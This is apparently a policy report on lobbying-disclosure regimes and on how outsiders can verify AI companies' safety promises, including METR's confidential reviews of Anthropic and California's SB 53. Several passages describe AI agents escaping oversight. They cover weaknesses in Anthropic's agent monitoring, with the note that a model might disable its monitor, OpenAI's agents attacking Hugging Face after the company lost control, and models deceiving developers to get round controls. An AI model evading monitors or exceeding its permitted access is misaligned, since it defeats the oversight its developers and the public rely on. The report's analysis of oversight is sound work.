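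The Irish act also bars ministers and senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues without permission for a year after leaving office. In 2020 Michael D'Arcy, who had recently been a junior finance minister, became head of an investment industry association without asking for permission, and the regulator had no power to punish him. Under an amendment in force since 2024, the regulator can fine a person up to €25,000 and ban them from lobbying for up to two years.

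Canadian lobbyists file a report by the 15th of each month on the previous month's conversations with ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. The report gives the date, the officials' names and the subject. It covers only spoken conversations arranged in advance, so it leaves out emails, texts and chance meetings. When an official starts a conversation about policy, the lobbyist usually doesn't have to report it. In January 2026 the lobbying commissioner lowered the threshold at which a company must register, from about a fifth of one employee's working time to eight hours of lobbying in four weeks. The commissioner cannot impose fines and has to refer suspected offences to the police.

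### Logs that officials keep

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews draft regulations. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires OIRA to keep a public log during its reviews, listing the date, participants and subject of every substantive conversation with outsiders, including phone calls. Only the head of OIRA or a chosen deputy may hear outsiders who ask to discuss a draft, and OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the draft to any meeting with them. The order sets no deadline for updating the log, and nobody can enforce it in court.

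Anyone may ask OIRA for a meeting. According to OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*, visitors get 30 minutes by phone or video, while officials stay in "listening mode" and may ask only clarifying questions. The office publishes the attendees' names, their organisations and any documents they bring. It takes no minutes, as OIRA (2019) explained, so a company can keep its request out of the log by making it only orally.

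In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order changing the meeting process, but Clinton's order still applies. In February 2025 he extended OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the FCC, so the log now also covers meetings about their important draft rules. In August 2026 OIRA's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* still had links for viewing and requesting meetings.

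The Securities and Exchange Commission's Crypto Task Force also keeps an online log of its meetings, with the agenda of each and any materials the visitors provided. According to the SEC's *Crypto Task Force Meetings*, the log reflects requests submitted through an online form, so meetings that officials arranged themselves might not appear.

Since December 2014, European commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of Commission departments have had to publish the date, place, organisation and subject of their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. Since January 1, 2025, the rule has covered all Commission managers, who must also publish minutes. Officials who don't comply risk little more than criticism. Lobbyists face a stronger penalty. Commissioners and senior officials are supposed to meet only organisations that have joined the EU's Transparency Register and disclosed their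 clients, budgets and interests, and an organisation that breaks the register's code of conduct can be removed and lose that access.

British departments publish their ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, usually about three months after the quarter ends. The returns give the month or date, the organisation and the purpose. Guidance in force since January 2024 extended them to a wider group of senior officials and made clear that scheduled calls count as meetings. The duty comes from the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister enforces, and there is no fine for breaching it. Britain also has a statutory register of lobbyists, but it covers only people who lobby for paying clients, not a company's own employees. Transparency International UK estimated in 2015 that it included about 4 percent of lobbyists.

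Chile's lobbying law, in force since November 2014, requires officials to record who came to a meeting, whom the visitors represented, whether anyone paid the visitors, where the meeting took place, how long it lasted and what it was about. Public bodies publish the entries every month. An official who fails to record a meeting on time can be fined about $700 to $2,000, and more for knowingly recording something false. An official who grants a meeting to one side must give equal treatment to others who request one on the same subject.

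### Advisory committees and the energy task force

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) applies when the US government sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership. The government must normally announce the group's meetings at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend, and make the minutes and papers available. Groups made up entirely of federal employees are exempt. In the litigation over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that this exemption still applies when outsiders take part in meetings, as long as they have no vote or veto over the group's decisions.

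In January 2001 President George W. Bush created a task force under Cheney to draft a national energy policy. Its named members were all senior officials, so it did not follow FACA. It met nine times in about four months, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and then sent the president its recommendations. The press reported that energy executives, including some from Enron, had access to the task force. Two campaign groups, the Sierra Club and Judicial Watch, sued to find out who had taken part.

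The campaigners relied on a 1993 ruling about a health care task force. The federal appeals court in Washington had held that an outside consultant who took part regularly enough could be a member in practice. If lobbyists had been members of Cheney's group in that sense, FACA applied. But the campaigners needed records of the meetings to prove it, and the government refused to hand them over. In 2004 the Supreme Court criticised their requests for documents as far too broad and sent the case back, according to FindLaw's *The Decision Dismissing the Lawsuit Against Vice President Dick Cheney*.

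In May 2005 the appeals court ruled unanimously against the campaigners in *In re Cheney* (2005). It held that an outsider counts as a committee member only if they can vote on its decisions or, if it works by consensus, veto them. According to RCFP's summary, the court likened someone who gives a committee important information but has "neither a vote nor a veto" to an aide who accompanies an official to a meeting. The National Security Archive (2005) noted that the ruling effectively ended the attempt to learn who took part.

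The names came out in 2007, when the Washington Post obtained a list of about 300 people and groups who had met the task force or its staff. Officials met 13 environmental groups in April 2001, after they had already held at least 40 meetings with others, mostly from the energy industry, and prepared a first draft. A dated attendance list was enough to reveal this, and it contained no trade secrets or advice to the president.

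FACA still works when outsiders make up the committee. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists to write a report that questioned the severity of global warming. They met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the group was an advisory committee and should have followed the act. By then the government had released the group's records, and the judge accepted this as a sufficient remedy, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The public got the records months after the group had published its report.

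As far as anyone knows, the AI companies at the August briefing had no vote on the framework, so *In re Cheney* would almost certainly defeat a FACA claim about it. Meetings under the Accord could look more like an advisory committee if officials asked the six companies to agree on joint recommendations for safety standards. Collecting each company's separate opinion would not make the group one. FACA also lets the director of national intelligence exempt that office's committees for national security reasons, and the current director, Jay Clayton, helps run the working group on the Accord.

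### Limiting contact with the tobacco industry

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes further than disclosure. Article 5.3 of the treaty, which has more than 180 parties, tells governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 explain how:

- Officials should meet tobacco companies only when they strictly need to in order to regulate them.
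- They should hold any such meetings in public where possible, and disclose the records.
- They should reject partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry, including voluntary codes that replace enforceable rules.
- They should not accept the industry's help in drafting tobacco policy.

Governments that ignore the WHO tobacco treaty's guidelines face no fines. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. A campaign network's 2023 index of tobacco industry interference in policy found none of the 90 countries it covered free of interference. The network wants stricter controls, and its scores depend on volunteers and local groups, so the index is better for locating problems than for measuring them.

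A similar rule for AI would have barred the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the Accord, since all three are non-binding agreements with the industry. The tobacco rule assumes that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, because tobacco kills people who use it as intended. Few people would say that of AI, and governments need AI companies' help to test the companies' models. The second guideline is easier to apply to AI, because officials can meet companies as often as they like and still publish a record.

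### What goes missing

The fullest audit of a meeting log is the Center for Effective Government's *Disclosure at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*. The centre, a campaign group that favoured stronger regulation, examined OIRA's records on environmental, vehicle safety and workplace safety rules from October 2001 to January 2013:

| Subject of the rules | Meetings | Written comments | Phone calls |
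|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 581 | 26 | 9 |
| Vehicle safety | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Workplace safety | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 647 | 28 | 9 |

OIRA held 43 meetings on one coal waste rule in under six months but recorded no written comments or phone calls about it. The centre found it hard to believe that none of the visitors had brought a document or called afterwards. It had no independent evidence of missing calls, so the figures only raise a suspicion that the records are incomplete. The centre also found that disclosure of meetings had improved since 2002, according to Government Executive's *White House Regulatory Office Too Quiet About Its Activities, Study Finds* (2013).

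Disclosure can also depend on the rank of the officials involved. Clinton's order requires OIRA to release the documents it exchanges with the agency whose rule it is reviewing. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained that OIRA applied this only to exchanges by branch chiefs and their superiors, although most exchanges took place at lower levels. POGO also criticised OIRA's 2019 proposal to collect more details about visitors, because it covered only formal meetings about a single rule and had no means of enforcement. By 2016 the budget office had carried out nine of the 25 related recommendations made by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

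The FCC's notices looked better. In 2007 the GAO examined hundreds of them from four rulemakings and found that most seemed to comply. Several did not, including one that omitted the name of the organisation the visitor represented. The FCC received only one or two complaints a year about undisclosed contacts in these proceedings, but the GAO did not find this reassuring, because people cannot complain about meetings they don't know about.

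In Europe, the main gaps have been phone communications and meetings with lower-ranking staff. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the EU's published information left out phone calls, emails and meetings with staff below the top ranks. The 2025 change extended disclosure to some of those staff. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with the head of Pfizer during negotiations over a vaccine contract. The newspaper asked for the texts, and the Commission replied that it did not have them. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release the texts because the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not find them.

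In a similar British case in 2020, David Cameron, a former prime minister, sent ministers and officials dozens of messages on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company he advised. Ministers didn't have to declare them, because text messages didn't count as meetings. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, described departments' quarterly meeting disclosures as late, scattered and short on detail. It recommended publishing them monthly in one searchable database and requiring that they also cover lobbying by message, but departments still publish their meetings quarterly.

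Chile's fines did not prevent evasion either. Press reports in 2023 and 2024 revealed that several ministers had met business leaders over dinner at the home of the lobbyist Pablo Zalaquett without recording the meetings in the register. The government argued that the dinners were not lobbying.

To find a meeting missing from a disclosure register, an auditor needs a second record, such as a calendar or visitor log. *Koch Lobbyists and Opus Dei* (Elliott, 2017) used visitor logs that the White House had fought to keep secret to show that the budget director, Mick Mulvaney, was seeing many corporate and conservative groups. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked in March 2025 for the calendars of senior budget office officials and sued in 2026 after receiving nothing. Ireland's system partly avoids the difficulty of getting a second record, because the regulator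 can compare returns from different companies that lobbied the same minister, and journalists can compare them with the minister's published diary.

### Whether disclosure changed who was heard

No good study has measured whether officials meet fewer companies once they have to publish the meetings. Counting usually begins when the register does, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Contacts do continue under disclosure rules, and Canadian lobbyists file roughly 30,000 monthly reports a year.

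Meeting registers don't seem to have made access more balanced either. In the first six months of the Commission's disclosure rule, its top officials declared 4,318 meetings with lobbyists, and Transparency International's EU office classed more than three-quarters of them as corporate. Eight years later, Corporate Europe Observatory used the same public records to count 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Meetings at OIRA still skewed heavily towards regulated industries a quarter-century after Clinton's order, according to POGO's *Greater Transparency Needed for Regulatory Review Meetings*. Banks also dominated the published meetings on the Volcker Rule.

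These counts come from groups that campaign against corporate influence, but anyone can repeat them from the public records. Some imbalance is natural, since companies have more staff to send to meetings and know their products in more detail.

Making access conditional on registration has had a clearer effect. The EU's register had about 7,000 entries when senior Commission officials began to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists, and more than 12,000 by 2024. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but it was fastest soon after the rule.

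Timing probably determines how useful a disclosure is to people who weren't invited to the meeting. If a lobbyist meets FCC officials on Tuesday and an opponent reads the notice on Thursday, the opponent can respond before the commissioners vote. Supporters of the 2011 change, including an association of local government officials, argued that this helps organisations with few resources most, because they cannot keep staff at the FCC to find out what others are asking for. By the time a British charity reads about a minister's meeting in a return published three months later, the minister may already have made the decision.

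### The August 4 briefing under each regime

In judging how each of these regimes would have applied to the White House staff and the companies at the briefing, it matters that officials called the meeting, and that they did so mainly to explain a text they had described as finished. The Yicai article by 高 reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director held the meeting and that only the companies there would receive the details.

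| Regime | What someone would have had to publish | When | Exception for national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC notices | Probably nothing, because officials had not published a proposal. After a proposal: attendees and a summary of each company's arguments | August 6 | Yes, for military matters, foreign affairs and classified information |
| OIRA log | Nothing, because the framework is not a draft regulation. For a regulation: date, names, subject and handouts | No fixed date | Yes, the order leaves out most military and foreign affairs rules |
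| FACA | Nothing, because the companies had no vote. For an advisory committee: notice, minutes and papers | Notice by July 20 | Yes, officials can close a session, but normally still have to announce it |
| European Commission | Date, place, companies, subject and minutes | August 18 | Yes, if publication would harm an important public interest |
| UK returns | Companies and purpose, if a minister or very senior official took part | About the end of December | Yes, on the same grounds as in freedom-of-information law |
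| Ireland | From each company that argued for a change: the officials, the subject and the result it wanted | September 21 | Yes, if disclosure could threaten the security of the state |
| Canada | Probably nothing, because officials called the meeting. Otherwise: date, officials and subject | September 15 | No general one |
| Chile | If companies argued for a change: participants, whom they represented, place, length and subject | September 1 | Yes, but officials must report the meeting confidentially to the comptroller |
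| Tobacco guidelines | Records of the meeting, which officials should hold only if strictly necessary | No fixed date | Not specified |

The three American regimes would have required no disclosure, even if they had applied to the White House staff involved. The FCC's rules come closest to requiring it, but when the agency adopts a policy without first publishing a proposal, the duty to disclose begins only when it releases the text, so a government that never released the text would never have to disclose the meetings. The European Commission's rule would have produced the most information, because it applies whether or not anyone lobbied.

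The rules that depend on lobbying fit the earlier stage better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft before August 1, and Irish rules would have required each to report by September 21 what result it wanted. Under the FCC's rules, written comments on a published proposal would have gone into the public file along with any summary of a meeting about them.

Security exceptions differ in how much they keep from the public. The FCC exempts any presentation that "involves a military or foreign affairs function" or classified information, according to the eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings*. A company that discussed one classified benchmark in an hour-long meeting could apparently keep the whole meeting out of the file, including the names of those present. Ireland's test is whether disclosure itself would threaten the state's security, which a list of well-known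 AI companies seems unlikely to do. If officials discussed classified benchmarks on August 4 but nobody's presence was secret, the two tests would give different answers on whether to disclose who attended.

Chile lets officials keep a meeting out of the public register if publicity would endanger national security, but they must report such meetings confidentially once a year to the comptroller general, who audits the government. A U.S. equivalent would be a confidential list of undisclosed AI meetings, given to the GAO or the congressional intelligence committees. Someone outside the White House would then know how many meetings officials had left out and could ask why.

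## Whether outsiders can check promises made in private

A register of meetings can show who talked before a company made a promise, but not whether the company kept it. The 2023 White House commitments are a good test of whether the public can find out, because their text is public but the talks and most of the evidence behind them are not.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company has security practices for the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories. They gave a point only where the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024,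 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 76.7. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Forum members are mostly large companies with staff to write safety reports, so some of that gap may reflect how much they publish rather than how they behave.

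Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of about 17 percent, and eleven scored 0. (The study's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it lists average about 17.) The next lowest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4 percent, with eight companies at 0. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public safety information with governments, because they had announced testing agreements with the US institute. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models.

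### What a company's silence means

A score of 0 means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept the promise without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually say so. A reward scheme for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so perhaps 95 percent of the companies that run one disclose it. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights, so perhaps only 30 percent of those that do it well describe it. If half of the companies keep each promise and those that break it publish nothing, a silent company has about a 5 percent chance of having kept the promise on reward schemes and about a 41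 percent chance of having kept the one on weight security. These percentages are only illustrative, but by this reasoning the eight zeros for reward schemes are stronger evidence of broken promises than the eleven for weight security.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that its encrypted messaging prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that generate either.

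The vague wording also made scoring harder. The researchers singled out the promises to advance privacy and protect children, which don't say what a company must do. Notes from the 2023 talks, if any exist, might show what the two sides meant. The method also needs a text to take its questions from, so nobody outside government and the companies could use it on the unpublished 2026 framework.

### What companies said when asked

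In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate accord on AI in elections. It asked for a statement on each numbered promise by January 16 and said it would publish an analysis. It later posted the correspondence.

The companies' answers varied widely. Amazon's general statement (Schrantz, 2025) described how the company encrypts its customers' data but did not mention model weights. Google addressed all eight commitments. On weights, it wrote that it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure under its security framework, a claim that is hard for an outsider to test.

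Inflection, a smaller developer, scored 0 for weight security in the scoring study. It told the Brennan Center by email that it encrypts its weights and allows only staff who have passed additional background checks to handle them. If that is true, it scored 0 because it had not disclosed these measures publicly, but readers have no way to check the company's claim.

Inflection also volunteered some shortcomings. It had no formal watermarking system, although it got full marks on that commitment in the scoring study, presumably because the promise applies only to makers of audio and visual models. It was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models 18 months after promising outside testing. Inflection knew that the group it told planned to publish, so a company may admit faults even when it expects publicity. These faults were fairly mild, though, and a company might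 be less open about a serious one.

### Late and missing reports after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by March 2025 had published one by then. xAI published only a draft in February. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and published the final framework in August.

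Safety reports on individual models have been harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British legislators accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers had checked the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text did not set a deadline for reports on each model or name anyone to decide such disputes.

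Even so, outsiders could see that a document was late or missing, and could quote the promise back to the company. They have no such evidence when a company neglects something internal. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period to July 15, that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the public product would probably not have revealed this, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to publish it.

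The same difference runs through most of the promises that companies made at the White House and in Seoul:

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists, and its date | Whether staff follow it |
| Report a model's abilities and limits | The report | Results that the company left out |
| Reward people who report flaws | The terms of the scheme | How many flaws the company left unfixed |
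| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Marks in the model's output | Little, if they have tools to detect the marks |
| Test models before release | Published results | How thorough the tests were |
| Share risks with governments | That an agreement exists, if someone announces it | What the company told officials |
| Protect model weights | A theft, if it comes to light | The defences |
| Stop work on a model whose risks are intolerable | Whether the company released it | Whether development continued |

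### What METR saw at Anthropic

For the items in the last column, the public has to rely on someone with access. Anthropic has given METR confidential versions of its risk reports, and METR has published its judgment of them. The reports contain the company's claims about its models rather than promises to a government, but they deal with the same subjects as the Accord's internal controls, such as monitoring what models do. They are therefore a fair test of what a confidential reviewer can add.

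Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

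Anthropic was fairly frank about monitoring in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). One automatic monitor read roughly half of the text that the company's AI agents handled, and a second stage picked about 50 cases a week for people to review. Anthropic admitted that monitoring didn't cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, but described these methods only in the confidential version. Examples left out of the public report led outsiders who read the confidential version to think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

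Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The next review involved much more access. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and took no payment apart from free use of the company's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as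 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the figure highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR also reported that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it.

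Readers got the conclusion without most of the evidence for it. They can see that the method matters, because the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But they cannot assess the internal evidence that persuaded METR to prefer the higher figure.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was redacted more heavily than some of METR's earlier work. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

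METR was also able to compare Anthropic's public and private reports. The public one said in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate but omitted its uncertainty.

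That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

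### How far to trust a confidential reviewer

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

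METR's published reviews partly address the concern that it might merely be protecting a friend, because it would probably have been gentler if it were. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The October and November reviews also contained unwelcome findings.

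The objection about authority is stronger. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement after a bad review, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its next review. METR also wrote in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game them. Its reviews are therefore most useful when the company is broadly honest but may have overlooked something or described it too favourably.

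A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with complete access would have to rely on judgment, and outsiders can't assess that judgment without the evidence. Cotra concluded that the field cannot develop safety standards this way. The scoring study's researchers pointed to a similar problem on a smaller scale when they recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept.

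### The companies' reasons for holding back

Companies reply that disclosure can weaken security, and for model weights this is partly true. It would help a thief to know which staff can copy the weights and which alarms protect them. Wang and colleagues accepted that full openness about these defences could undermine them. But they also found enough public information to credit at least one company on each of their three weight-security questions. Anthropic had disclosed that it runs an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments with access controls. General statements like these give a thief little help, and other companies could make them too.

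Anthropic had a stronger reason for withholding details of the weaknesses in its monitoring. It wanted to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, since a model that had read how to disable its monitor might be able to do it. This is a reason to withhold the details but not the fact that weaknesses exist, which Anthropic didn't hide.

The reason given for the November redactions is harder to assess. Keeping research methods from competitors protects Anthropic's business. It may also protect the public, if faster progress at other companies would be dangerous. Readers can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But it wrote that some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

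## Ways to disclose part of the record

METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss is a small example of partial disclosure, which means giving different parts of a record to different audiences or at different times. Governments can do this in five main ways: publishing a record after a delay, publishing a summary of a confidential filing, showing the full record to a few cleared overseers, letting an independent reviewer read the record and publish conclusions, or giving outside groups a seat in the talks.

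### Publishing after a delay

Disclosure can be delayed until a set date or until an event. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, while Project Zero waits until a software maker has had time to fix a flaw. An event usually suits AI better, because nobody can predict when a company will release a model or when a rival will match it. But if a government review is to be published "on release" and the company abandons the model, the review stays secret permanently. Officials can prevent this by adding a final date, such as 12 months after the review began.

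Executive Order 13526 requires US officials who classify a document to choose a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If they can't settle on one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. So if officials classified the 2026 framework properly, its secrecy has an end date. But a small developer that first read the framework in 2036 would be too late to make use of it.

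### Summaries of confidential filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires AI developers to publish some information and give other information to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They can remove anything that would expose trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

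The confidential part of the record under California's SB 53 goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials can share the reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the public cannot request them because SB 53 exempts them from the state's Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Starting in 2027, the office must write an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Because there are so few developers, the report may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

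The definition of an incident is narrow. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they broke into computers but did not physically hurt anyone. The attack might still count under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute that for a long time. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether a company filed one unless the company or the state tells them.

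In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The cover of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If so, a duty to report would not have helped in those weeks, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. One reason to require public assurances like these is that a court can compare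 them with what happened.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports.

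Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write its own rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it may be able to clarify what companies must report without waiting for the legislature. It can also accept reports made under federal rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

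The European Union asks AI companies to tell regulators more than they must publish. Under the AI Act, companies whose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice also send the office their full safety frameworks and a report on each such model around the time of its release. They promised to publish summaries of these documents, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish by default and justify anything they leave out.

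Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the act, to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore fine a company for a poor filing, but Article 78 does not require it to tell the public how many filings it receives or how good they are.

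Support for publishing safety frameworks is fairly broad. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, state bills and international rules show signs of a consensus on publication. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Summaries fail mainly in two ways. First, companies write their own, and a statement can be accurate but misleading, like Anthropic's August sentence about the speed of its research. Second, key terms can stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

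### Overseers who can see everything

Legislators, inspectors general and judges can read secret records on the public's behalf. A legislator can question officials in a closed hearing, an inspector general can audit an agency without waiting for a complaint, and a judge can order officials to release records if somebody sues. Each has limits. For example, the Commerce Department and the NSA have inspectors general, but the White House offices that Protect Democracy sued do not. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

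The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records shows how oversight by people cleared to see secret information can fail. Some members of Congress learned that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law to permit the collection. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the public would be stunned to find out, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining why. The public learned about the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

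Congress then changed the rules for the surveillance court that had approved the programme. The government must now review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as practicable, or at least an unclassified summary. The court can also appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in its closed hearings. An AI law could similarly require officials to publish a short statement whenever they interpret a secret threshold in a new way.

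### An independent reviewer

METR's reviews of Anthropic depend on the company's permission, but Illinois's frontier AI law requires large developers to hire independent auditors. The state enacted the law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Advocates had failed to get the same requirement into the California and New York laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

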